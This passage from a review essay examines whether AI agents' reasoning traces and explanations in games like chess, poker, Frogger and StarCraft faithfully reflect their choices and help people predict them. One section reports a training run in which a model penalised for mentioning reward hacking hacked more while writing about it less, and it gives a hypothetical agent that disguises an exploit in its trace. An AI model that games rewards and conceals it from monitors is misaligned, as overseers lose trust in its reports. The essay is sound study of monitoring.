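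GPT-4.1-mini was also a very weak player. Only 51% of its moves were legal, and 8% matched the solution. A decoder that knows the rules may be less likely to name an illegal move, even when the explanation clearly points to it. A stronger player's explanations might be easier to decode, or its reasons might be subtler and harder to put into a paragraph.

A novice would be wrong to take the chess vocabulary in the explanations as a sign of good play. In pawn endings, 78% of explanations mentioned an idea that suits such positions, such as promoting a pawn or using the king actively. The decoder recovered the chosen move from 55% of these explanations and 26% of the others, but the move was correct only slightly more often, 14% of the time compared with 11%. In rook endings, moves explained with a fitting idea were correct slightly less often than the others.

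Parfenova calls recoverability a proxy for faithfulness, and there are good reasons not to claim more. A commentator who knows which move a player made can write a paragraph that identifies it, even though the paragraph had no part in the choice. Gemini Pro did much the same for other people's gameplay when it wrote SIMA 2's bridge data. Recoverability can also be low for a faithful explanation. If a model chose its move because "the king should be active", and three king moves fit that description, the decoder will often pick the wrong one. The score also depends on the decoder's skill at chess and on the masking, which can remove true reasons along with clues that give the move away. If the model moved a pawn to promote it, the harsher masking deletes that reason.

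### Text that changes the choice

A more direct approach is to change the text in front of a model and see whether its choice changes. Parfenova did this with a third model, Qwen2.5-32B, by calculating how likely it was to write each legal move as the best one. Models write moves in pieces called tokens, so the score of a move *m* made up of the tokens *t*₁, *t*₂, … is

score(*m*) = Σₖ log *p*(*t*ₖ | position, explanation, *t*₁ … *t*ₖ₋₁).

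With the position alone, the correct move was among the three highest-scoring ones in 36% to 42% of the 50 puzzles. Parfenova then added an explanation that GPT-4.1-mini had written for a different puzzle. The figure fell from 42% to 26% with brief explanations and from 40% to 22% with explanations that included calculations, but only from 36% to 30% with lesson-style explanations.

The paragraph about a different position influenced how Qwen ranked the moves, although it explained nothing about the board and Qwen should have ignored it. Showing that text affects a decision therefore does not show that the text is a good account of that decision. The experiment also tested how one model used another's words, so it does not reveal how GPT-4.1-mini used its own.

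In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied models that read their own earlier reasoning, and the text appeared to help a great deal. Eight models played simple grid games whose rules they had to discover. They received the position as text that gave only each object's colour and coordinates. In one condition, the models reasoned before each move, and the program copied that reasoning into the record they received on later turns. In the other, the record contained only past positions and actions.

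DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65% of the levels with reasoning and 18% without it, and Qwen3.5-397B fell from 55% to 19%. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, did not fall. It solved 11% with reasoning and at least 13% without it, although Botos and colleagues describe the collapse as uniform across models.

In the second condition, the researchers removed the old notes and also switched off the models' reasoning mode, so the models could not reason in writing about the current move. The drop could come from losing the notes, from losing the chance to reason about the current move, or from both. To separate these causes, the researchers would need a third condition in which a model reasons on every turn but never sees what it wrote before.

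DeepSeek V3.2's notes suggest why the reasoning might be useful. At the start of one game, the model had not identified which object it controlled, and its first trace ran to more than 12,000 characters. It chose "up", and when the dark blue object moved from (6,9) to (6,8), it wrote that this object must be the player. Later it died on touching a gold object and wrote that gold was dangerous, although the name had suggested treasure. An agent that keeps such conclusions in its record does not have to work them out again from a long list of coordinates. Observers can also use a conclusion like "gold is dangerous" to predict many of the agent's later moves.

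A trace can be useful to the agent in this way and still be an incomplete account of its moves. Suppose an agent writes "Fetch the orange key, then take it to the green door." If deleting this note left the agent wandering, that would show the note had an effect. But the note does not explain why the agent walked around the left side of a wall. It may have gone left because its input still included its earlier moves, and it went left last time. An action can depend on anything in the agent's input, whether or not the agent writes about it.

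Botos and colleagues found that after winning a level, some models replayed the whole winning route on their next attempt, even when they had already written down a shorter one. A model that had gone to the door, then the key, then back to the door would repeat the wasted first trip, although its own text described going straight to the key. The models took a median of 45 to 88 steps to win again, compared with 32 for people. The habit was weaker in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models. An observer could have predicted the smaller models' next moves correctly from the previous round, but not from the written plan.

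### Checking explanations against the facts of the game

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different Wang from the other poker study) also studied poker. Six language models played in text against one another and against five simple programs with fixed styles, such as a "maniac" that bets heavily with almost any hand. Before each action, a model wrote a short rationale and filled in a form with its intended action and the main considerations behind it. Each model also kept a numerical profile of every opponent.

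Two auditors, a program with fixed rules and a language model, then checked each explanation. The language model read the explanation along with the action and with calculated facts such as pot odds and equity. The researchers called an explanation faithful if its claims, the action and these facts agreed. They called it rationalised if it contained contradictions or implausible justifications, or left out important considerations.

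| Stage of the hand | Rationalised, according to the language model | Rationalised, according to the fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 31% | 15% |
| After three shared cards | 61% | 27% |
| After four | 64% | 33% |
| After five | 65% | 39% |

Wang and Zhang's team take this as evidence that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex. But neither auditor looked at what caused the action. Suppose a model folds because it always folds a seven, but writes that its equity was below the pot odds. If its equity was in fact that low, the explanation passes the audit. If the model instead called because "sevens are lucky today" and wrote exactly that, the auditors would probably mark the justification as implausible, although it is the more faithful of the two. The audit measures something closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, as judged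 by someone who knows the odds.

The rise after the first shared cards may also be partly due to the auditors. Wang and colleagues report that the audits become less reliable at the later stages, where they found the most rationalisation. The fixed rules marked all 278 high-risk actions as rationalised, compared with 11% of the others, so their results may have depended more on the action than on the explanation.

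The audit still helps a watcher in one way, by catching explanations that are wrong about the game. A newcomer to poker would not notice that a stated reason conflicts with the odds, but a program could flag the conflict.

The opponent profiles allowed a proper test of cause and effect. Each profile rates an opponent's traits, such as aggressiveness, from 0 to 1. The researchers changed one rating *p* to

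*p*′ = σ(log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ± 2.5),

where σ is the function that turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. An opponent with a rating of 0.5 for aggressiveness would go up to 0.92 or down to 0.08. They left the cards, the bets and the written descriptions unchanged, and ran each condition 50 times to allow for the models' natural variation.

The change altered the agent's action in about 26% of cases for aggressiveness and 27% for risk tolerance. Nearly nine in ten of these shifts went in the expected direction. So the models used the profiles, and an observer who could see that an agent considered an opponent reckless would learn something about its next decision. In most cases, though, even a drastic change in the profile did not alter the action. This may only mean that the cards mattered more, since a player with a very strong hand will raise against anybody.

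### What changes when the agent reads a picture

None of these four studies gave the models images. The poker and chess models received cards and positions as text, and the grid-game models received colours and coordinates. The results bear on the stated-reasons claim, but they don't cover how agents like SIMA 2 first work out what is on the screen.

An agent can make an error in that step and still derive a decision from what it wrote and carry it out. When Gemini 2.0 Flash kept shooting at a corpse in Doom II, its decision followed from its statement that the enemy was still alive, and it did what it had decided. The explanation may even have been faithful, since believing the enemy was alive would account for the shots, but the enemy was dead. A check for consistency between the agent's text and its actions would have found no error.

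Access to the screen also makes tests that edit the reasoning harder to interpret. A model solving a text-only puzzle may have little besides its own written steps to go on, but a game-playing agent can look at the screen again. If a tester changes "nearly dead" to "at full health" and the archer still retreats, the agent may have ignored its written reasoning all along, or it may have noticed that the edited sentence didn't match the health bar and sensibly trusted the screen.

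A tester could tell these possibilities apart by changing the screen and the text independently. If the agent relies on only one of the two, its behaviour should match one of the last two columns.

| Health bar on screen | Health in the written reasoning | Agent that relies on its text | Agent that relies on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Retreats | Retreats |
| Low | Full | Stays | Retreats |
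| Full | Low | Retreats | Stays |
| Full | Full | Stays | Stays |

In ordinary play the screen and the text usually agree, as in the top and bottom rows, so an observer cannot distinguish the two agents just by watching. An observer can distinguish them when the screen and the text conflict, as in the middle rows. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used conflicts of this kind, between a screenshot and the code behind it, in their experiment on websites.

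Real agents may mix the two sources, relying on the screen for health and on their notes for anything no longer visible. It would therefore be worth editing notes about facts the current screen doesn't show, such as whether the player has already spoken to the man with the shield. If the edit sends the agent back to talk to him, its written memory is guiding its play. AVA would need a stricter test, in which the tester also changes the health values in its unit data.

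### Training can make a trace less informative

Even if a trace is a good guide to an agent's choices today, further training can change that. Google found an example while preparing its Gemini 4 Argon model, which *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) announced in October. In one small training run, a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

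Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest in its work, when it was hacking somewhat more and writing about it less. This probably happened because hacks earned a reward but sentences about them incurred a penalty, so the model did best by hacking without mentioning it. Google also examined a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view, so that it could no longer incur the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which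 supports the idea that the penalty caused the decline.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. At the end, the model's reasoning still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks, so it had become less informative but not useless.

The same thing could happen with game-playing agents in many ways. A language-model agent trained to win in SMAC might discover that the computer opponent stops chasing it, and write "The enemy won't follow me here, so I will wait." Developers who dislike this could penalize any reasoning that mentions it. If winning still earns a reward, the agent may keep standing in the same place but write "I am holding a strong defensive position," which sounds more like a good player's reasoning.

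Developers might also shape an agent's traces for reasons other than discouraging cheating. If they want the agent to be pleasant to watch, they might reward traces that are short, confident and easy to follow. That could favour explanations that leave out doubts and odd considerations, whether or not these still affected the moves. Viewers would probably rate such traces higher.

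## Do explanations in words help people work out what an agent will do or wants?

Viewers may prefer explanations that are short, confident and easy to follow, but these do not necessarily help them understand the agent. Some researchers have therefore tested whether explanations help people with tasks such as predicting the agent's next move or naming its goal.

### What people liked in Frogger

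Ehsan and colleagues studied people's preferences in 2019 using Frogger, a game in which the player steers a frog across a busy road and then across a river, jumping from log to log. Sixty people played a version that paused for ten seconds after each move and recorded their spoken explanation of it. Software transcribed the explanations, and the players could correct the text. The researchers trained the network that wrote the rationales on the resulting set of about 2,000 moves paired with explanations.

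They built two versions of this network. The "focused-view" version received only a 7-by-7 window around the frog, while the "complete-view" version received the whole board. When the frog stepped right, the focused-view network generated an explanation about cars to the left and in front. The complete-view network generated the explanation that the frog would now have "more time to react if a car comes from either side."

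In one study, 128 people watched five moves, each with three rationales. One came from a neural network, one was a player's remark chosen at random, and one was the remark three researchers agreed was best. People rated the network's text well above the random remarks and below the best ones. The researchers acknowledge that random remarks are easy to beat, so the result mainly shows that the text was not nonsense.

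One statement participants rated was "This rationale helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did." But human players made the five moves, so there was no agent's decision to understand. Some participants judged the statement by asking whether they would have given the same reasons themselves, which tests whether the reasons are plausible.

In a second study, 65 other people compared the two versions. When asked which gave them more confidence in the agent, 48 chose the complete-view text and 15 chose the focused-view text. Similar majorities chose the complete-view text when they imagined a robot explaining a mistake (46 to 17) or an unexpected action (45 to 18). Many felt that the complete-view text came from an agent that planned ahead.

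That impression could easily be wrong. Ehsan and colleagues found that an RL agent could learn to play Frogger well from a limited window. If the complete-view network described such an agent's moves, it might mention a truck the agent had never received as input, and viewers would credit the agent with foresight it didn't have. This is compatible with the researchers' aims, since they said rationales need not reveal the true decision process. But neither study asked anyone to predict a move, so the results don't show whether the text people preferred was also more useful.

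### Predicting a rescuer's next move

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, asked 29 people, mostly students, to predict what agents would do in a simulated disaster area of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, and a medic rescues victims, who may be hidden under it. Participants watched an agent move around and predicted what it would do next, then read an explanation and predicted again.

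The agent did not write the explanation. The researchers' method treats the agent as a closed box and produces the text in three steps:

1. It records what the agent does in many situations and trains a decision tree to imitate it.
2. For the move in question, it follows the tree's yes-or-no questions down to the answer. This gives a list of facts, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble."
3. It gives a language model the list and the move, and the model writes an explanation, for example that the engineer seems to be looking for rubble to remove.

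For comparison, participants also read three other kinds of explanation. A language model wrote the first from raw samples of the agent's situations and moves, without the tree. The second was only the list of facts, and a human expert wrote the third.

Zhang and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Someone with a 50% chance of being right has odds of 1, and an odds ratio of 14.15 would raise that chance to about 93%. The paper's main text and appendix give the same three ratios for different comparisons.

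| Tree-based explanation compared with | Odds ratio, appendix | Odds ratio, main text |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 14.15 | 4.01 |
| Text written from raw samples | 18.14 | 14.15 |
| The list of facts | 4.01 | 18.14 |

The appendix is probably right. Participants made a prediction without help before reading each kind of explanation, so the comparison with no explanation had the most data and should have the smallest standard error. The ratio with the smallest standard error is 14.15.

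Whichever version is correct, the tree-based text helped people predict the next move, and the text written from raw samples apparently did not. In both columns, the tree-based text has a bigger advantage over the raw-sample text than over no explanation. A language model wrote both texts, so the benefit came from the information in the tree and not from fluent writing alone.

A separate test without participants suggests why. The researchers chose moments when an engineer's move would fit either clearing rubble as soon as it is found or exploring every room first. In 20 cases where the agent was exploring, GPT-4 identified its strategy 90% of the time with the tree's facts and never with the raw samples. Without the tree, it defaulted to the guess that an engineer in a disaster area would be clearing rubble, which is sensible in general but was wrong in these cases.

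The tree's facts didn't help with every question. When a rubble-clearing agent was about to complete its goal by removing the rubble in front of it, GPT-4 correctly predicted the move after that in only 40% of cases with the tree, compared with 65% when it had no information about the agent's habits. The tree's facts concerned the goal the agent was finishing, so they were little help in predicting what it would do next.

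An explanation also has to match the number of agents involved. In the rescue game, the medic cannot reach a hidden victim until the engineer has cleared the rubble, so an explanation of the medic alone may leave out why it is waiting. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that people answered more prediction questions correctly when explanations covered how the agents' tasks depended on each other and which tasks were uncertain than when they described only what individual agents did.

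### Liking, trusting and checking the text

In the rescue study, people predicted about as well with the tree-based text as with the human expert's, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.455). This is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds, because the test uses only cases in which one explanation led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one, and there were just 16. The p-value corresponds to a 10–6 split, and the split would have had to be at least 13–3 to be significant at the usual level.

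Participants clearly preferred the expert's text, even though it did not measurably improve their predictions. They liked the raw-sample text about as much as the tree-based text, although they predicted much worse with the raw-sample text. In interviews, some participants said they noticed that the raw-sample text did not fit the agent's strategy, but they accepted it because it could have been valid for another agent.

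Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark false statements. The odds that someone marked an explanation as false were 1.62 times as high when it contained a false statement, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.609). The researchers conclude that people cannot reliably detect such errors. However, the 95% confidence interval, calculated from their standard error, runs from about 0.26 to 10, so the study was too small to rule out that people are fairly good at it. Still, the result means that nobody should rely on viewers to catch mistakes.

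False statements did not significantly reduce people's accuracy either, perhaps because an explanation with the wrong room number could still correctly convey that the engineer is exploring.

A bigger limitation is that the tree only approximates the agent. In the rescue game, it chose the same move between 83% and 100% of the time, depending on the agent and its strategy. The system writes an explanation only when the two agree, so participants never received one for a move that the tree got wrong. Those may be the moves that puzzle observers most. The tree can also choose the right move for a different reason, and the researchers say the text is not guaranteed to describe the agent's real decision process. They argue that a rough account can still be useful, just as people get by with rough ideas of what their pets want.

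The method also needs structured state. To use it with an agent that plays from the screen, someone would first have to turn the image into a list of objects, as with Delfosse and colleagues' trees.

### From a move to a goal

Observers often want to know what an agent is trying to achieve, not just what it will do next. Towers and colleagues tested whether explanations help with this by asking 100 people which of the four Ms. Pacman goals an agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions with each of four types of explanation, which gave 400 answers per type.

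| Explanation | What it covers | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | A series of moves | 53.0% | 60.3% of 58 answers |
| Text and chart of expected rewards | The next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% of 31 |
| Sentence naming the next action | One move | 28.7% | 20.8% of 48 |
| Saliency map | Influences on one move | 22.5% | 24.4% of 45 |

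With the plain-language sentence, people gave 115 correct answers, compared with about 100 expected from guessing, a difference that could easily be chance. When they were very confident, they were right 10 times out of 48, and guessing would give 12, so high confidence was no sign that they were right. With the videos, very confident people did better than average.

But people thought the two types of explanation had helped them about equally. On a five-point scale of how well an explanation helped them understand the agent's goal, the sentence scored 3.50 and the video 3.56. These ratings alone would not have revealed the gap of 24 percentage points in accuracy.

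The sentence failed because different goals often lead to the same move, not because it was false or badly written. Suppose there are dots to Ms. Pacman's left and a ghost to her right. An agent that seeks dots goes left to eat them, and one that tries to survive goes left to avoid the ghost. One that hunts for energy pills may go left because there is a pill further along. Only the agent that tries to lose a life has a good reason to go right.

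If the four goals are equally likely to begin with, the probability of a goal *g* after a move to the left is

*P*(*g* | left) = *P*(left | *g*) / Σₕ *P*(left | *h*),

where the sum covers all four goals. Say that each of the first three goals leads the agent left 90% of the time and the last does so 10% of the time. Each of the first three then has a probability of 0.9/2.8, or about 32%, and the last has about 4%. Even someone who reasoned perfectly would name the right goal only 32% of the time, which is not far above what people managed.

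In a next-move test, the same sentence would give away the answer, so an explanation's score depends heavily on the question.

The text and chart about expected rewards extended much further into the future, but they helped with only one goal. People identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, because it was the only one whose expected rewards were negative. For the other three goals, their accuracy averaged about 30%. Those three agents all had positive expected rewards, so people had to work out which pattern of rewards matched which goal.

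The study is not evidence that videos work better than words, because the video showed a whole series of moves and none of the written explanations described one. People would probably have learned much more from a sentence such as "It passed two energy pills and is heading straight for a ghost" than from "It will move left."

Some evidence suggests that richer text can reveal goals. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system tested on simulated cars. A language model can use a simulator to test what would have happened if another car had been absent or had acted differently. In one example, a car had changed lanes, but it stayed in its lane when the simulator removed the vehicle in front. The system could therefore explain that the car had changed lanes because that vehicle blocked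 its path.

These explanations improved the accuracy of goal prediction by 23% for four of the five language models that wrote them, while the accuracy of action prediction was about the same as with other explanations. But the predictor was also a language model, and people may not learn as much from the text.

### Words compared with videos

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared text with video more directly. The text described an agent's general habits rather than a single move. To produce it, a program turned 50 episodes of play into captions, such as what was in front of the agent and which way it turned, and GPT-4 Turbo condensed the captions into a summary. The video showed highlights that an existing algorithm had selected for importance and variety.

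The agents played a simple game in which they had to find a key and unlock a door. One agent pursued this goal efficiently, another could perceive only a 3-by-3 area, and a third moved at random. The 192 participants watched two minutes of an agent's play, then judged both kinds of summary. *From Actions to Words* (2026), the published version by Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, reports that 75.5% preferred the text.

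Next, participants received a summary of one kind and had to match it to one of three short videos of different agents. They did this for all three agents. Both kinds of summary led to more correct answers than guessing, but neither was significantly better than the other for any agent. Even so, for the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident than those who watched the highlights.

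The task may have favored the video, since people had to match one video to another. Readers of the text had to translate words into movements, and they still did about as well. This is a good result for someone who would rather read a paragraph than watch 20 clips.

The comments are more worrying, because one participant mistook a description of the agent's habit for the mechanism behind it. This participant wrote that the text had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. But GPT-4 Turbo had received only captions of the agent's play, and the agent was a trained neural network into which nobody had written a rule about walls. The description is still useful and may well help someone predict the agent's next turn.

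A description of an agent's behavior can seem correct to experts without explaining why the agent acts that way. One agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, chose every action at random, so its behavior did not come from a strategy or a misunderstanding of the game. GPT-4 Turbo's summary of the agent still listed a "Poor Survival Strategy" and attempts to craft items without "understanding of prerequisites". Experts who had watched the agent gave the summary's points an average score of 0.93 out of 1 for correctness.

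The experts compared the text with what they saw on video, and an agent that acts at random does survive poorly. Their agreement shows that the text matched the agent's behaviour, but it can't show that the text gave the right cause. A reader who took the summary literally might try to fix the agent's strategy.

### An explanation without words

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, also used a version of Crafter, but they explained the agent's failures with pictures. Their agent takes images as input and learns a world model, which predicts the next state of the game from the current state and an action:

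*P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The researchers added a reverse model that works backwards from a result and an action to the state that came before:

*P*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ).

Suppose the agent should have collected milk but walked past the cow. The forward model predicts what would have followed if the agent had collected the milk. The reverse model generates a picture of the scene that would normally have come before that outcome. A viewer can compare this picture with the actual scene to see how it differed from what the agent expected.

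Singh and colleagues trained agents to make coffee from strange recipes in an unchanging kitchen, then moved, blocked or removed something in it. Seventy people watched the agents fail and tried to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it. Guessing would be right one time in 16, or about 6%. All participants saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw the generated pictures.

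| What had changed | Correct with the pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| An object the recipe did not need was missing | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| A necessary object had moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Something blocked a necessary object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| A necessary object was missing | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

This is one of the clearest gains in accuracy in these studies. The group with the pictures took about as long to answer and also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, so ratings can rise along with accuracy.

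However, the task was close to a game of spot the difference. The agents had trained only in the unchanged kitchen, so the generated pictures probably looked much like it. An ordinary picture of the original kitchen might have helped people just as much, but no group in the study received one. The method, as Singh and colleagues describe it, also does not check whether the agent would choose the expected action if shown the generated scene.

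The most interesting case is the missing object that was not needed for the recipe. Viewers had little reason to suspect it, because a person making coffee would not need it. The agent had come to depend on it anyway, and the pictures helped some people discover this. A plausible account of how a sensible cook behaves would have misled them.

The result gives the shared-view claim some indirect support. An agent that learns to predict images can show what it expects as images like those on the screen, so the viewer doesn't need a description in words. But a program could also draw such images from structured state, and the study did not compare the two approaches.

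### When a model explains its own answer

None of these explanations was a reasoning trace. The closest evidence about how people use a model's own explanations comes from outside games. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. GPT-4 wrote some explanations before answering, as reasoning, and others afterwards, as justification.

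When people had the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers in 700. A gain this small could be due to chance or to a second look at the question. As with the short-sighted agent, reading an explanation raised people's confidence much more than their answers justified.

Language models gained far more from explanations on the same kind of test. On average, explanations raised a stronger model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a weaker model's by about 30. These averages cover explanations by three models, not only GPT-4, so the comparison with people is rough. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports that self-explanations helped a second model predict the behaviour of every model tested, and found signs that a model's own explanation contains information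 an outside observer could not supply.

So the text can contain useful clues that people fail to use. This is a reason for caution about studies that use a language model in place of people, including the one on simulated cars. In the self-explanation study, the model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The participants' notes show that the explanations helped most when they gave a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, GPT-4 had explained that certain programmes provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. A participant could use this to predict how GPT-4 would answer when asked whether only a few students are guaranteed lunch.

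Other explanations contained no such criterion. In one, GPT-4 described a purchase as possible "if all conditions align". The new question changed a condition, and the participant could not tell whether GPT-4 would still answer yes. Some explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction. In one of these, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this as a sign of how it would judge police officers, but the comparison did not determine GPT-4's next answer.

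In a game, a rule such as "I pull back any unit with less than a quarter of its health" is likewise more useful than an explanation of why one archer retreated. But a clear rule also makes the observer more confident, so it misleads them more if the agent breaks it, as Haiku sometimes did in poker.

An observer couldn't tell from either the rule or the single reason whether the agent is trying to win quickly or to lose as few units as possible, because a wounded archer might retreat in both cases. The text would have to mention a choice where the two goals lead to different actions, such as whether to sacrifice the archer to end the battle a minute sooner.

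A test of reasoning traces in games would need to separate the benefit of reading the agent's own words from the benefit of reading any commentary. One group could watch replays alone, a second could watch them with the agent's trace, and a third could watch them with a commentary that another model wrote from the replay. All three would then predict the agent's moves in new positions. If the second group did no better than the third, the trace would be no more useful than the commentary, which another model could also write for an RL agent that produces no text.

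## Do experts and novices understand the same agent differently?

The result of such a test could depend on who takes part. A StarCraft professional can tell a good move from a bad one, and someone who trains RL agents knows how an agent might learn bad behavior. Researchers call both experts, but few people know both subjects, and those who know only the game may misjudge an agent differently from those who know only RL.

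The AVA study grouped people by their knowledge of the game, and experts saw a much bigger gap between the two agents than novices did. The scores don't show why. In a series of studies between 2018 and 2021, Margaret Burnett and other researchers at Oregon State University had examined more closely how people judge a StarCraft player. None of those studies involved a language-model agent, but they show what experienced players pay attention to.

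### What experienced players ask about

*Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge et al., 2018) reports a study of 20 students who had played StarCraft II for at least ten hours but did not study computer science. Working in pairs, they watched a 16-minute replay and tried to make sense of an AI player's decisions. They could pause, rewind and inspect any unit. The researchers could not find a program that played well enough, so the "AI" was really a human professional whose name they had hidden.

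Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI*, compared the students' questions with explanations that 16 professional commentators, known as shoutcasters, gave in ten tournament games. The researchers sorted 1,024 explanations by the question or questions each one answered.

| Question | Times the students asked it | Commentators' explanations that answered it |
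|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | 148 | 595 |
| What could happen? | 16 | 376 |
| How should one play? | 9 | 233 |
| Was that a good move? | 8 | 112 |
| Why did the player do that? | 14 | 27 |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 7 | 6 |

Earlier research on other kinds of software found that people mostly want to know why a system did something, but here both groups were much more interested in what was happening.

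The commentators had a practical reason for this. To explain why a player did something, they had to connect it to an earlier event while new events were unfolding, and they often interrupted themselves to keep up. They sometimes gave a general rule instead. One said that when four enemy units are across the map, a player needs more Zerglings and therefore fewer workers. A listener can then infer why the player has stopped making workers, and can use the rule later.

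The students' questions are weaker evidence that people don't want reasons. They were asking their partners, who could not know why the "AI" had acted. The researchers also counted only questions, so they left out remarks that imply a "why" question, such as "It's interesting that it still hasn't taken" certain resources. About half of the "why" questions came up when something surprised the students. Two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, so the totals mostly reflect what four people wanted to know.

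The commentators' habits partly support the shared-view claim. They could see the whole map, whereas a player sees only the areas near their own units. In the ten games, they switched to a player's restricted view 36 times, usually to check what the player's scouts had discovered. They needed to know what information the player had before they could judge the player's decisions. However, this is a reason to show people the agent's information, whether it arrives as pixels or as numbers.

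The students missed things even though they knew the game. Players built new bases at eight points in the match, and most pairs described such decisions as critical, but only one pair noted all eight. Fights were the main distraction. Once fighting began, the students almost stopped noting the scouts' actions, while professional commentators on the same match kept discussing them. AVA's raters had less to miss because its battles are almost entirely fighting.

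The students' beliefs about the player also affected how they saw its play. One thought the player was good at a repetitive task "because he is an AI". Another attributed play that seemed human to "the AI trying to act like a human." Someone who believes this cannot count even perfectly human play as evidence of a human player. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by not telling their raters which agent they were watching.

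### When AlphaStar ignored the conventions

Penney and colleagues later studied how experts reacted to a real AI, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. The researchers analysed the live commentary, a commentator's later review of the replays, and MaNa's own review.

StarCraft players often use buildings to wall off the entrance to their base. AlphaStar rarely did, which the commentators considered a clear mistake. When it did build a wall, in its third game against MaNa, he was puzzled and said, "I don't see any tendencies." The researchers point out that DeepMind had used five different networks under the name AlphaStar, so MaNa may have been looking for one player's habits across games played by several. Knowing how DeepMind had built the agent would have helped him with this, but more knowledge of StarCraft would not have.

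In other cases the experts changed their minds about the game itself. Players believe that 16 workers, called probes, are enough to mine the minerals at a base, and the game's display turns red above that number. AlphaStar often had more than 20. The commentators first called the extra workers inefficient, but after AlphaStar had won ten games in a row, one of them, Artosis, suggested that "maybe all of us have been undermaking probes". MaNa also had 21 workers mining minerals in a later match, which he won.

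Artosis went back to the replays, where the income display showed that AlphaStar was earning more than its opponents. He suggested that the spare workers replace those lost in raids or are ready to move to a new base. Both are good reasons to build more workers, but they may not explain why AlphaStar built them. Artosis recognized the risk of inventing reasons when he discussed some of AlphaStar's other moves, saying, "You don't want to just rationalize everything".

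The experts sometimes reached different conclusions. In one game, AlphaStar put up a small support building inside MaNa's base. MaNa laughed, and Artosis called it "about as worthless as anything could ever be". After about eight minutes of analysis, Artosis decided it had been a worthwhile sacrifice because it might have distracted MaNa's army. MaNa had suspected a master plan while playing, but when he reviewed the game he said AlphaStar's choices had made no sense and blamed his own mistakes for the defeat.

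AlphaStar also marched its army up narrow ramps, which human players avoid because they cannot see what is at the top and an opponent can split their army in two. This won it some games and got it into trouble in others. A rater who saw only one of these replays could reasonably call the habit brave or foolish.

But sometimes a move that looked stupid really was a mistake. MaNa found that when he harassed AlphaStar with a single transport ship, its entire army marched back and forth across the map. Artosis immediately recognised this as a fault.

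### A step-by-step review

People may disagree about an agent only because they used different methods to judge it. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, tried to reduce this problem with a fixed procedure. They adapted it from the debriefings the US Army has used since the 1970s and intended it for people who know the subject but not necessarily AI.

The assessor first learns the rules and the agent's objectives. The rest of the review repeats these steps, in the first of the two studies after every three decisions:

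1. The assessor says what should happen in the next few rounds.
2. They watch the rounds and describe what did happen.
3. They suggest why it happened and write down anything good, bad or interesting. Only then do they see the agent's explanation.
4. They say whether they would let the AI make such decisions for them, and what they would change.

The order is sensible because assessors say what they expect before they know the result, and give their own explanation before they read the agent's. This makes it harder for a fluent explanation to persuade them that they had understood all along. However, the opening question is ambiguous, because what "should" happen could mean what a good player would do or what this agent will do. Only an answer about the agent tests whether the assessor can predict the agent's behavior.

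Dodge and colleagues tried the procedure in two studies with an agent that played a custom game built in StarCraft II. Participants said it helped them organise their thoughts and think logically about the agent, and they considered the agent's behaviour from many angles.

In the second study, the researchers also compared two kinds of explanation. One gave only the value the agent placed on each action. The other showed part of its search tree, which contains the future situations it predicted for each action. With the tree, participants could compare the agent's predictions with what happened next and find some that were false. They couldn't check a list of values this way, because the screen doesn't show whether an action was worth 40 points.

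Both studies were qualitative, and people can feel more organised without being right. The procedure could still help compare experts with novices. If both groups followed the same steps and still disagreed, the cause would more likely be what they knew than where they happened to look.

### Players who know nothing about AI

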